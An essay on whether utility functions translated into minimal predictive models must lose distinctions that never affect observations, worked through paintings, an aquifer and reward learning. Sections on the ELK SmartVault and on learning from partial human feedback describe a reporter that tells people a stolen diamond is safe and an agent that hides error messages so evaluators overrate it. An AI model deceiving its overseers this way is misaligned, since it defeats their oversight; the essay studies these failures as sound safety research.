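People can have values about matters they can't affect. Someone who wishes distant galaxies well would act differently, given the chance, from someone who wishes them misery, just as Peirce's diamond would have resisted scratching although nobody ever tried to scratch it. On a strict theory of revealed preference, a utility function only summarizes someone's choices, so a term that never influences a choice describes nothing. But the absence of such choices only limits our evidence about what a person values, and doesn't show that the person has no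 values about these matters.

What people say they hope for is also evidence of what they value, but only if they are sincere and know their own minds. Saying "I hope they are happy" is behaviour, but $v$ doesn't explain it in the way it usually explains choices, because saying it does nothing to make distant people happy. De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that we can also infer some of a person's values from their other values, because human values have a rational structure. For example, someone who helps strangers on every continent, and cares no less about those who are far away, probably also cares about strangers too far away to help. The inference could be wrong, but it is a better guess than that their concern stops exactly where their influence does.

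The person who hopes that a missing friend is living happily somewhere used to visit and write, which showed that they cared. Now that nothing they do can affect the friend, their choices no longer show whether they care. If a value existed only while choices could reveal it, they would have stopped caring when they lost their last chance to help.

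## Whose predictions decide which distinctions count

A person may never observe anything that depends on whether a missing friend is happy, but the friend observes such things every day. The claim that a difference affects no predictions is therefore always about a particular observer's predictions. An agent that translates its utility function into a predictive quotient has to choose whose predictions to preserve, and that choice determines which of its values the translation keeps.

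### What a quotient takes from its observer

At least five things about an observer affect which histories merge.

| Feature of the observer | Histories that merge | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | An original and a good copy, for someone with only their eyes | A scanner |
| Actions | Two texts of a sealed letter, for someone who cannot open it | Permission to open it |
| Memory | Two pasts that led to the same view of a room, for someone who remembers only the present | A diary |
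| Place | A thriving and a ruined colony, for people on Earth | Being in the colony |
| Time horizon | A sound tree and one with rotting roots, for someone who predicts only tomorrow | Predicting next year as well |

An observer who gains sensors, actions, memory or a longer horizon may separate histories that used to merge, and can keep every distinction they already made. But an observer who moves can also lose data. The colonists, for example, know how they are doing but not what has happened to the people they left behind.

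The point about memory matters in practice for machine learning. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) explain in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* that two histories can end in the same observation but support different beliefs about the hidden state. A program that assigns rewards based only on the latest observation has to treat the two histories alike, even if one probably led to a much better state.

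Which distinctions count also depends on where the line between observer and world is drawn. The collector's memory of the swap distinguished the two pasts only if recalling it counted as receiving data, and a diary raises the same question. The method of Rosas and colleagues works for any division of a system into two parts. It separates the two pasts if the diary is counted as part of the world, but if the diary is counted as part of the collector, it merges them once the entry has been written.

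### Two observers and four states

Nora has inherited some paintings. Each is either an original (O) or a replica (R), and belonged either to her grandmother (G) or to a stranger (S). Nora can tell from family letters which were her grandmother's, but she can't tell an original from a replica. Her AI system has a scanner that detects these replicas, which are good but not perfect, but it has no access to the letters. An original that belonged to her grandmother is worth 10 to Nora, and any other painting is worth 0.

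As long as Nora and the AI can't exchange information, they sort the four possible states of a painting into different classes:

$$\text{Nora: } \{OG, RG\},\ \{OS, RS\} \qquad\qquad \text{AI: } \{OG, OS\},\ \{RG, RS\}.$$

A partition can express a utility function only if all the states in each class have the same utility. Both of these partitions put OG, which is worth 10, in a class with a state worth 0, so neither can express what Nora wants.

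Their common refinement keeps two states together only if both observers do. No two states meet this condition, so the refinement has four classes and can express any utility function on the four states. The finest common coarsening puts two states together if either observer does, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Nora merges OG with RG, the AI merges RG with RS, and Nora merges RS with OS, so all four states end up in one class. Game theorists, following Robert Aumann, use this coarsening to define common knowledge between two people. By this definition, Nora and the AI have no common knowledge about the painting.

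If the four states are equally likely, the best least-squares translations are as follows.

| Partition | OG | RG | OS | RS | Share of the variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| The AI's | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Common refinement | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Finest common coarsening | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | All |

With Nora's partition, the AI would stop a thief from taking her grandmother's original, but not from swapping it for a replica that had also belonged to her grandmother. With its own partition, the AI would accept any stranger's original in exchange. With the coarsening, it would have no reason to protect one painting rather than another. Only the refinement gives the right answer in every case, but it requires storing two bits about each painting instead of one.

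It isn't enough for Nora and the AI to score each painting separately and add the scores, because Nora values a combination of two facts and each observer knows only one of them. The best totals are 7.5 for OG, 2.5 for RG and OS, and −2.5 for RS, which still lose a third of the variance. These totals would identify the right painting to save from a fire, but they would also justify paying up to 5 to exchange a stranger's replica for a stranger's original, although both are worth nothing to Nora.

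If the AI can tell Nora the result of a scan, the difference between an original and a replica is no longer idle for her, because she may hear a different report in each case. This works only if the reports depend on the scans. If the AI called every painting an original, Nora would learn nothing from it and her partition would stay the same.

### If the observer is everyone

One could avoid favouring any particular observer by taking the common refinement for all people, wherever they are. This model distinguishes a thriving colony from a ruined one, because the colonists' own observations differ, and it does the same for inhabited regions beyond the event horizon. If it includes people of the past, it also distinguishes a history with a forgotten massacre from one without, because the villagers saw what happened. Nobody has to collect all these observations in one place. Someone on Earth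 can use the model to predict what the colonists will see without ever being able to check the prediction.

A refinement of everyone's separate predictions can still miss a distinction that their pooled data would reveal. Suppose a traveller beyond the horizon has a painting's encrypted certificate and someone on Earth has the key. Neither person's predictions distinguish the original from the replica, so the refinement doesn't either. The horizon prevents anyone from combining the certificate with the key.

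Some differences don't affect predictions even when everyone's observations are combined. Nobody was at the centre of the Sun to see whether its particles formed a chocolate cake, and nobody will ever visit Moore's beautiful world or his heap of filth. Which distinctions the model keeps also depends on who counts as an observer. If only humans do, the model treats a forest where animals suffer unseen the same as one where they flourish. A designer could add observers until the model separated everything that seemed to matter, but then the designer would be drawing distinctions based on values rather than on what prediction requires.

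For an ideal observer who sees everything at every moment, no histories merge. Every utility function on histories can then be translated, but the quotient is the same as the original model. If the ideal observer sees everything only from now on, some pasts may still merge, because black holes or collapsing quantum states may have erased the difference between them.

### A diamond on camera

An AI system can draw finer distinctions than the people it works for. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates its locks and other devices. Part of the system, the predictor, uses a camera's recent images and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted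 videos they would approve of.

A sequence of actions too complicated for people to follow might let a robber replace the diamond with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera. The video would still show a diamond, so people would rate it as highly as a video of the real one. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor apparently has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

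More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. Christiano and colleagues would rather train a "reporter", an additional part that uses the predictor's internal variables to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer.

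Two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* works out the values of the human concepts from the predictor's variables. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. They agree in all the simple cases, but when the tampering is undetectable, the direct translator reports it and the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. The human simulator has access to the predictor's finer partition but answers in terms of the coarser one that people get from the video. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator will fit that data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

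Christiano and colleagues expect each human concept to be some function of the predictor's variables. For example, if the predictor records what is at every position in space, one can calculate whether the diamond is in the vault or in a robber's bag. But such a function exists only if the predictor separates every pair of states that the human concept separates. *Eliciting latent knowledge* makes a good case that the predictor has to represent a swap while working out how it will look, but it is less clear that the predictor must still represent the swap a week later. If the fake will always look right on camera, whatever the vault does, the most efficient predictor treats the fake and the diamond as the same state, while the owner still distinguishes them because a jeweller could tell them apart. There would then be no direct translator for the later state for any training method to find.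 *Prizes for ELK proposals* notes that all the counterexamples found so far involve a mismatch between the predictor's model and the human's, which is what one would expect if the difficulty lies in relating two partitions of the possible states.

The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, suggests asking why the model predicts that the video will show a diamond. Normally the image stays the same because the diamond's atoms stay in a stable arrangement. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because the robber made the fake look similar. The test is meant to work even if the replica matches the diamond atom for atom, since the arrangement is then the same only because someone carefully restored it after a huge disturbance.

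This distinguishes between histories, as someone who cares about provenance needs. But it works only if the predictor's calculation includes the theft. Once the perfect replica is in place, it stays in view for the normal reason, so a test that began with the next frame would find nothing wrong. The Alignment Research Center also acknowledges that it does not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation.

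### Feedback from people who see only part of the world

Developers often teach AI systems what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare examples of the system's behaviour, a program infers a reward function from their choices, and the system learns to maximize it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what such choices reveal when people see only part of what happened.

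Let $G(s)$ be the return of a sequence of states $s$, meaning its total reward. The evaluator sees only the observations $o$ and believes with probability $B(s \mid o)$ that $s$ produced them. The expected return is then $(BG)(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$, and the evaluator prefers $o$ to $o'$ with probability

$$P(o \succ o') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[(BG)(o) - (BG)(o')]}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that the evaluator chooses the better option more reliably. Lang and colleagues proved that another return function $\tilde G$ leads to exactly the same choice probabilities if and only if

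$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

Here $c$ is a constant that doesn't affect what is best. $G'$ is a change in returns that some assignment of rewards to states could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the ambiguity. The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes unlimited comparisons and chooses according to the formula. It also assumes that the learning program has an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs, but those beliefs don't have to be accurate.

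The collector's painting is an example of this ambiguity. The collector believes with probability 0.9 that the painting is the original, and comparisons with an empty wall, worth 0, can reveal that the painting is worth 9.2 to the collector. That fits the collector's real values of 10 for the original and 2 for the replica, but it also fits values of 9 for the original and 11 for the replica, since $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 11 = 9.2$. A program could therefore fit the collector's feedback perfectly and still rank the replica above the original.

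Feedback can sometimes reveal how someone values a difference they will never be able to check. Suppose the collector is certain that the painting is the original whenever a guard has been on duty, and so values a guarded painting at 10 and an unguarded one at 9.2. The two equations then have only one solution, 10 for the original and 2 for the replica. This works because the collector's beliefs vary with something they can see. The program also needs an accurate estimate of those beliefs. If it uses a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9 that an unguarded painting is the original, it will infer that a replica is worth 6. With a probability of 0.89, it gets 2.7, much closer to the correct value. Lang and colleagues proved in general that if there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

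Their own examples involve an AI agent that installs software while a person reads the log. In one, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The person's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases, so a return function that rewards hiding errors may fit those choices. In the other example, the agent can print a long log that the person would rather not read. A short log leaves the person unsure whether the agent installed the second package, but only one return function fits the person's choices, because returns have to be sums of rewards for individual states.

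A program that wrongly assumes the evaluator sees everything does worse. It gives an original and a replica the same value, 9.2, as the predictive quotient did. Lang and colleagues studied training based on this wrong assumption, in the case where the state alone determines the observations. They proved that a system that is optimal by the standard of such training but not truly optimal will either make people overestimate its performance more than a truly optimal system would, or sacrifice real value to keep them from underestimating it.

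When ambiguity remains, the program has to choose among return functions that fit equally well. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls these candidates the feasible set and proposes a robust way to handle them. But robustness can have odd results for idle distinctions. If the collector has only judged unguarded paintings, their feedback determines the value of a 90% chance of an original but not of any other chance. A program that judged each option by its worst case could reject a guard as firmly as a thief, because both would change that probability.

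### Models of what the evaluator believes

Real evaluators don't assign probabilities to complete sequences of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think about features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security flaw. The evaluator's feedback depends on their estimate of how strongly each feature is present, while the true return depends on how strongly it is actually present. The feedback leaves no ambiguity about the true return if the true features of every possible sequence of states are weighted sums of the features the evaluator believes they saw in the examples.

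In one of the paper's cases, a programmer rates four pieces of code and fails to notice that one has a security flaw. As far as the programmer can tell, none of the four has a security flaw, so the ratings provide no information about how bad one is. A program learning from these ratings could infer a return function that rewards security flaws. Adding a fifth piece of code with a flaw that the programmer does notice solves the problem, even though the programmer still misjudges the earlier piece, provided the program has information about which flaw the programmer missed.

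Since nobody can write down exactly what an evaluator believes, Lang and Forré also ask when a different model can take its place. The substitute can represent the same values and feedback if a linear function translates its features into the evaluator's, both for what really happened and for what the evaluator believes happened. This resembles refinement, because the substitute must make every distinction the evaluator makes and may make more. They tentatively suggest that the internal features of large AI models might be rich enough, but the proposal is preliminary.

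A richer model can leave more ambiguity and never leaves less. For example, if Nora thinks her grandmother's paintings are equally likely to be originals or replicas, she rates each at 5. In the common refinement, these ratings fit a value of 10 for the originals and 0 for the replicas, but they also fit the reverse. The refinement can express what Nora wants, but her ratings alone don't determine it. To resolve the ambiguity, she would have to rate paintings after seeing the scans, or say what she wants.

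Zolnouri and Cayci consider a learning program that is partly sighted itself. It estimates the hidden state from past observations, using a model that it has learned imperfectly, and then infers rewards from people's comparisons. More comparisons reduce the error due to limited feedback, but not the error due to the faulty model. To keep the second kind of error from building up, Zolnouri and Cayci assume that

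$$(1 - \kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

Both constants lie between 0 and 1. $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the next states that any two hidden states can lead to, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the smallest overlap between the observations they produce. In effect, the assumption is that the influence of earlier states fades quickly. Provenance violates this assumption because an original never becomes a replica, which makes $\kappa_P$ zero and the left side at least 1. A program might still learn how much someone values provenance, but this guarantee doesn't cover that case.

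### When the observers have different sensors

The translation methods from earlier sections assume more common ground than Nora and her AI have. De Blanc treats the sets of possible sensor readings and actions as fixed by the agent's body, and leaves replacing sensors as an open problem. His criterion compares how probable each reading is under the old and new models, so it is undefined if the two models have different sets of possible readings. Extending the old model to the new sensor would require specifying what each old state implies about the new readings, which is a large part of the translation itself.

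Leaving out the readings that the models don't share can produce nonsense. Nora's model has two states, "grandmother's" and "stranger's", and the AI's has "original" and "replica". The models share no readings. If no action ever changes a painting's state, the only remaining requirement is that translating a state into the other model and back should recover it. Matching "grandmother's" with either "original" or "replica" can meet this requirement, so De Blanc's criterion would give both translations a perfect score, although neither is based on what the words mean.

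Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies only when both agents give the same probabilities to some observables, and Nora and the AI have no such observables to start from. In the SmartVault, people and the predictor share the camera images, and they may give the same probabilities to what the video of a simple plan will show. Their probabilities will probably differ when people can't follow the plan, so the theorem would then fail to apply when the owner most needs a translation.

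Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that they predict alike and that have natural latents. Nora could create such parts by writing "grandmother's" or "stranger's" in two places on the back of each painting, where the scanner can read it, and having the AI print two copies of each scan result for her. If she and the AI can both rely on these records, each fact is redundant in the way the theorem requires. Nora could then state in either model that only her grandmother's originals are worth 10. For a perfect replica, the AI would have no scan result to print, and the records would have to come from someone who saw which painting was which.

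## Whether a translated utility function must discard these distinctions

Nora could tell her AI system what she wanted once both of them had records of each painting's history. For a predictively idle distinction, there are no records that the observer could ever read, so a predictive quotient merges the histories on either side of it. It can then seem that the agent's utility function has to stop distinguishing them too:

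1. A translated utility function has to be a function of the new model's states.
2. The new model's states are the classes of the predictive quotient.
3. A function on a quotient gives every member of a class the same value.
4. So a translated utility function gives the same value to any two histories that differ only by a predictively idle distinction.

### What the premises require

Premise 3 is a theorem, and a short one. Let $q(h)$ be the class that contains the history $h$, and let $V$ be any function on the classes. The value that $V$ gives to a history is $V(q(h))$. If $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same class, then $q(h) = q(h')$, and therefore

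$$V(q(h)) = V(q(h')).$$

The proof mentions neither prediction nor utility, so it holds for every quotient, and no cleverer translation can get around it.

Premise 2 is a choice. Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems identify the smallest model that predicts as well as possible, but an agent doesn't have to use it. An agent can plan with its full history as the state, so "compression is optional" (*Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity*, 2026). If the agent does use a smaller state, that state need not be unique or minimal.

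Researchers who compress histories in order to make decisions usually ask for more than prediction. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, consider an agent whose reward depends on a hidden state of the world, not on what the agent observes. They call the agent's summary $Z_t$ of its history $H_t$ an information state if it meets two conditions. It has to give the right expected reward for every action,

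$$E[R_t \mid H_t, A_t] = r(Z_t, A_t),$$

and it has to give the right probabilities for the next summary, $Z_{t+1}$. If the agent can update a summary step by step and the summary predicts every observation, it meets the second condition automatically. It can still fail the first. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, build the same requirement into their definitions. Even the states they call "observation-predictive" have to predict expected rewards as well as observations.

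Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it rules out much less than it seems to. The utility function has to take its inputs from the new model, but a designer can add to that model. The function could also take a whole sequence of states as its input. Suppose the collector reads a certificate, returns it to the drawer and burns it a year later. The histories in which it said "original" and "replica" end in the same causal state, but they pass through different states while the certificate is in the drawer. A utility function on sequences could assign them different utilities, though the sequence would have to be stored. Using sequences wouldn't help with distant galaxies, whose present condition never made any difference to the observer's states.

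The argument therefore shows only that an agent can't keep these distinctions in its utility function if it removes them from all of the function's inputs.

### The pond and the aquifer

An example from control theory shows how a minimal model can leave out something that the agent knows about. Every day a factory's waste adds $u$ units of a pollutant to a pond and another $u$ units to an aquifer deep below it. Half of the pollutant in the pond breaks down each day, but only a tenth of the pollutant in the aquifer. If $x_1$ is the amount in the pond and $x_2$ the amount in the aquifer, then each day

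$$x_1 \to 0.5\,x_1 + u, \qquad x_2 \to 0.9\,x_2 + u.$$

The managers measure the pond. Suppose that nobody can ever sample the aquifer and that nothing in it affects anything the managers will observe.

If the factory releases one unit a day, the pond settles at 2 units and the aquifer at 10. A second factory, clean until it releases 2 units on a single day, also brings its pond to 2, but its aquifer only to 2. If the two factories follow the same plan from then on, their ponds will give the same readings forever, so a model that keeps only the information needed for prediction puts both in the same state, which contains only $x_1$.

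Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved the general result. Experiments on a linear system's inputs and outputs can identify only the part that the inputs can influence and the outputs can reveal. Frazzoli (2011), in *Minimal Realizations*, gives the version for systems that change in steps. A transfer function summarizes how the output responds to the input, and for the factory it is

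$$H(z) = \frac{1}{z - 0.5}.$$

The aquifer's 0.9 doesn't appear in it. Lecture slides from Stanford call the missing part a hidden mode. Kalman compares his result to a theorem about automata by E. F. Moore (not the philosopher G. E. Moore). Moore proved that if every state of a machine can be reached from every other, then among the machines that no single experiment can tell apart from it, exactly one has the fewest states.

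Suppose that each unit released earns 3 units of utility, and that each unit in the aquifer does 0.4 units of harm a day to the animals that live there. A steady release of one unit a day then earns 3 units of utility a day and does 4 units of harm, so the factory should stop. The minimal model has no variable for the aquifer, so a utility function stated in it can include the profit but not the harm. The managers could try to penalize the amount in the pond instead, since the aquifer holds five times as much as the pond during a steady release. But that ratio doesn't hold after the releases stop. A week later, the pond holds 0.016 units and the aquifer still holds 4.8.

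The managers don't need the minimal model to tell them this. They know how much they released each day, and the law for the aquifer gives

$$x_2(t) = 0.9^t\,x_2(0) + \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} 0.9^k\,u(t-1-k).$$

They may not know the starting amount $x_2(0)$, but less than 1% of it is left after 44 days. In Yudkowsky's terms, the pollution in the aquifer is an implied invisible.

Kalman's theorem implies, though, that the managers can't have learned the figure of 0.9 from their own releases and pond readings. If the pollutant were a bacterium that multiplied by 10% a day in the aquifer, a daily release of one unit would bring the aquifer from zero to about 1,164 units in 50 days, and the pond readings would be the same. The managers need evidence from elsewhere, such as aquifers that people have sampled.

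Kalman gives practical reasons to worry about hidden modes. In one of his examples, simplifying the transfer function cancels a factor that belongs to an unstable part of the system, where any disturbance doubles about every 0.35 units of time. If an analog computer simulates a system with such a part, the disturbance grows unnoticed at first, but eventually the computer exceeds its working range and fails. So in practice, a distinction may seem to make no observable difference only because the model is too simple.

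### Five ways to respond

| Response | What happens to the penalty on the aquifer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require the states to predict value | It stays, because states with different penalties can't merge | The agent has to know its values before it builds the model |
| Define utility on a full model based on laws | It stays, as a function of $x_2$ | The agent has to find the aquifer in a model that it learned |
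| Keep a register beside the quotient | It stays, as a running total | No observation can correct the register |
| Give merged states their expected utility | It becomes an average over all aquifers below similar ponds | Protecting the aquifer is worth nothing |
| Accept the loss | It disappears | The agent no longer wants what it used to want |

### States that predict value

Computer scientists have a standard way to merge the states of a decision problem without losing value. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes it as bisimulation. Two states are equivalent if they pass the same step-by-step test as the corridor's cells, with the immediate reward for each action replacing the sensor reading. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) credits Givan, Dean and Greig with adding rewards to the definition for such problems. Under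 this rule, an original worth 10 and a replica worth 2 can never be merged, even if every observation is the same.

The rule can reverse which variables the model keeps. In the factory example, the daily reward and tomorrow's aquifer level both depend only on the release and today's aquifer level, $x_2$. If the managers know the starting amount, $x_2$ alone is an information state by Sinha and Mahajan's definition, and the agent could ignore the pond. The smallest state for making this decision then shares no variables with the smallest state for predicting the data.

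Only the reward condition forces the state to keep any distinctions. Ni and colleagues point out that a state that only has to predict itself could be a constant, which predicts itself perfectly but carries no information.

Some methods of compression preserve even less than this. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) looks for statistics that preserve only the difference in cost between two actions, but do so for every goal. Suppose the actions lead to uncertain points $Y_a$ and $Y_b$ on a plane, and the cost is the squared distance from a goal $g$. Then

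$$E|Y_a - g|^2 - E|Y_b - g|^2 = E|Y_a|^2 - E|Y_b|^2 - 2\,g \cdot (E\,Y_a - E\,Y_b),$$

so one number and one arrow on the plane are enough to choose correctly whatever the goal is. A state like this is useful to an agent whose goal may change. But anything that adds the same amount to both costs cancels, including the fate of people whom neither action affects.

The main weakness of value-predicting states is that the agent needs the utility function first. The method works less by translating values into a new model than by rejecting any model that can't express them. If the managers begin to care about a second aquifer next year, the model may already have merged that aquifer's states. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) calls for a model that can serve many tasks because it recovers everything about the environment's state from observations. But even that model couldn't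 recover the state of an aquifer that doesn't affect the observations.

The source of the rewards also matters. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) points out that a reward the learner receives can carry information about the hidden state. If the collector received 10 points a day for the original and 2 for a replica, the points would reveal which painting was on the wall. For the distinction to stay unobservable, the agent has to calculate the reward from its own model. It could learn the reward rule beforehand from paintings with recorded provenance.

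Exact equivalence is also fragile, since a tiny change in one probability can separate two equivalent states. Both papers on decision problems therefore propose measuring how far apart two states are. This suggests merging states when the loss would be small. A collector who values the original only 0.001 units more than the replica can merge them, while one who values it 8 units more keeps them separate.

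### Utility defined on a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes that an agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model's variables. He gives the example of his own dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief rather than from anything he is observing.

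Formally, the agent looks for the program $q_0$ that best explains its history $h$, favouring short programs as Solomonoff induction does. The program may leave its internal states $z$ uncertain, so the utility of the history is an average:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At every step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is true if exactly one of the old $r$ and $v$ was true, but one time in a hundred this result is reversed. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$, and scores a point whenever its action matches $r$. Its observations usually repeat every seven steps. Two true-or-false variables can't produce so long a cycle, so the agent infers a third. Hibbard also lets the agent overwrite its own sensor readings, and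 proves that it won't do so, because it would then know less about $r$ and score fewer points.

This shows that an agent can pursue something it never observes. But $r$ is not predictively idle, because $v$ reveals its value one step later. Hibbard's method might never find an idle variable. If the managers gave it only their releases and pond readings, the best program would leave out the aquifer, since including it would make the program longer without improving any prediction. If the data covered many sites, including some where people had sampled the aquifer, the best program would include it here too, because one short law would describe every site and the program would need extra code to leave it out at this one.

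Finding the right variable in the learned model is also difficult, because the designer has to describe it before knowing how the model will represent it. Hibbard instructs his agent to match "the environment variable that is not observed". He acknowledges that a description may match nothing, or several things, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. The size of a full model matters less, because the agent can leave most of it uncalculated, like the agent in *The Pointers Problem*.

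### A register that predicts nothing

A simpler option is to keep the causal state for prediction and store whatever else matters in a separate register. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* lists memory and prediction among six roles that a model's internal state can have, so the idea is not unusual. The collector's register would hold one bit for the painting's provenance. The factory's would hold one number, which the managers would multiply by 0.9 each day before adding that day's release.

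Errors in the register are the main danger, because no observation will ever reveal them. They matter less when they shrink over time. If the managers misjudge the aquifer, the error shrinks by 10% a day, whereas an error about the bacterium would grow by 10% a day. If the collector's bit flips, it stays wrong forever. Keeping three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption, reduces the chance that the majority is wrong to about 0.03%.

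The utility function also has to depend on the painting rather than the register. An agent that valued the register could get what it wants by writing "original" in it. An agent that values the painting and understands how the register works can see that changing the entry would leave the same replica on the wall, just as forged letters would do nothing for the missing friend.

A register's usefulness is limited by the choice of what to put in it. A law-based model helps with that choice, even if the agent then stores only the few variables it cares about.

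### Averaging, or accepting the loss

The other two responses keep the predictive quotient as it is. If half the factories whose ponds hold 2 units have 2 units in the aquifer and the other half have 10, averaging the two amounts gives every one of these factories a penalty of $0.4 \times 6 = 2.4$ a day, whatever its managers did. Protecting the thing itself becomes worthless, as it did with the average of 9.2 for the swapped painting. Averaging does no harm when the agent can't affect the hidden difference or learn anything about it, provided that the difference's value is separable from everything else. It therefore suits distant galaxies, at least while they stay out of reach, but not colonists who still need a warning about a valve.

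Some people would say that discarding these distinctions is no loss. Brodu (2009), in *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States*, regards two pasts in the same causal state as equivalent "for all practical matter".

This is correct for the utility functions that Brodu studies, which compare a prediction with what happens next. In his example, someone has to decide whether to put equipment outdoors. Putting it outdoors is worth 1 in sunshine and −2 in rain, and leaving it indoors is worth −1 in sunshine and 0 in rain. If $p$ is the probability of sunshine, the expected value is $p - 2(1 - p) = 3p - 2$ outdoors and $-p$ indoors, so the equipment should go out if $p$ is more than one half. All the pasts in a causal state give the same $p$, so merging them doesn't change the decision. *Math for AI safety* describes a framework with the same property, in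 which an agent's preferences are a probability distribution over the observations it would like to have.

Brodu's remark doesn't apply to people who care about more than their future observations. If the harm increases faster than the pollution, the managers with the aquifer at 10 have a much stronger practical reason to stop than the managers with the aquifer at 2.

An agent deciding whether to accept the loss also has to judge the change by its old utility function, since that is the only one it has before the translation. By that standard, the collector would give up all reason to guard the painting in order to save one bit of memory. Hibbard proves that, under some usual assumptions, an agent that can modify its utility function will not choose to do so. A large enough saving in memory might be worth a small loss, but accepting that loss would be a compromise rather than the correction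 of a mistake.

### Ghosts and the word "Niblick"

If an agent is allowed to keep distinctions that don't help it predict anything, it needs a way to avoid filling its model with them. The person in *The Pointers Problem* who values the happiness of ghosts is a useful test case.

It would be a mistake to keep ghosts in the model for this person's sake, because nothing supports the belief in ghosts. Their invisibility is not the reason, since a good model would also leave out a ghost that slammed doors, even though people could observe its effects. The missing friend may be just as invisible as a ghost, but there is every reason to think that the friend was born and went somewhere.

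The translation is easy if the person already allowed for the possibility that there are no ghosts, because their utility function then gives that possibility a value. It is much harder if all their other values depend on ghosts. Someone may believe, for example, that honesty matters only because their ancestors are watching. When they stop believing in the ancestors, their old utility function doesn't determine whether they should go on being honest, and no method of translation can settle the question, so they have to think about it again.

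Yudkowsky's example in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* is more extreme. In it, undetectable demons are watching you, and if you ever say the word "Niblick", they will torture 3^^^3 victims for a year, somewhere you can never check. That number is a tower of exponents made of more than 7 trillion 3s.

The demons are predictively idle, and so is the fate of the colonists. An agent that keeps every idle distinction and multiplies probabilities by stakes will avoid saying "Niblick". If the story takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior probability is about $10^{-301}$, which is far too large to offset the torture of 3^^^3 people. An opposite story, in which other demons torture just as many people unless you say the word, cancels the first only if the two are exactly equally probable, because even a tiny difference in probability is enormous when multiplied by 3^^^3.

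A predictive quotient has the advantage here because it merges the worlds with and without demons, but it also merges a living colony with a dead one. Another solution is to limit how much any outcome can count. If nothing could be worse than the loss of $10^{20}$ lives, the threat would be equivalent to losing $10^{-281}$ of a life, which is too small to affect what people say. Yudkowsky concedes that such cases break his principle in theory, but he can't think of one where it fails in practice.

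### A rule for what to keep

His distinction between implied and additional invisibles suggests keeping what well-supported laws imply and dropping the rest. Laws often imply that a variable exists without implying its value. The managers know that there is some amount of pollution in the aquifer even before they know how much, and it would be absurd to drop the aquifer because the starting amount was uncertain. So the agent should keep such a variable and give its possible values whatever probabilities the evidence supports. It doesn't have to store variables that its utility function ignores.

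| Case | What laws and evidence imply | What the rule drops |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect replica | One of the paintings has a continuous history that goes back to the artist | An essence that passed from the artist into the canvas |
| Region beyond the event horizon | There are galaxies much like the nearer ones, and perhaps life in some of them | A particular civilization that someone has merely imagined |
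| People out of contact | The colonists are still subject to the same biology and physics, so their equipment affects their chances | Undetectable guardians who will rescue them if it fails |
| Traceless past | The battlefield was either wet or dry, and people lived who left no record | A record of every event in a place outside the physical world |

The rule works best when applied to the people out of contact. The sender has tested the life support on Earth, knows who boarded the ship, and has no reason to think biology changes at the horizon. The model therefore keeps the difference between 900 survivors and 500, along with the reason to pay for the better equipment.

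The rule still gives a definite answer about the replica if the collector saw what happened, and a probability if they didn't. Either way, a guard who prevents a swap is still worth something. A collector who wanted only the painting's essence would lose that preference, as the debunking argument recommends, but one who wanted the painting with the right history could keep theirs.

The rule keeps the difference between flourishing and misery beyond the horizon, but the agent is very uncertain which of them is there. The laws allow for inhabitants in that region but don't imply that any exist. Dropping the inhabitants for that reason would be an easy mistake, and it would apply the rule too strictly.

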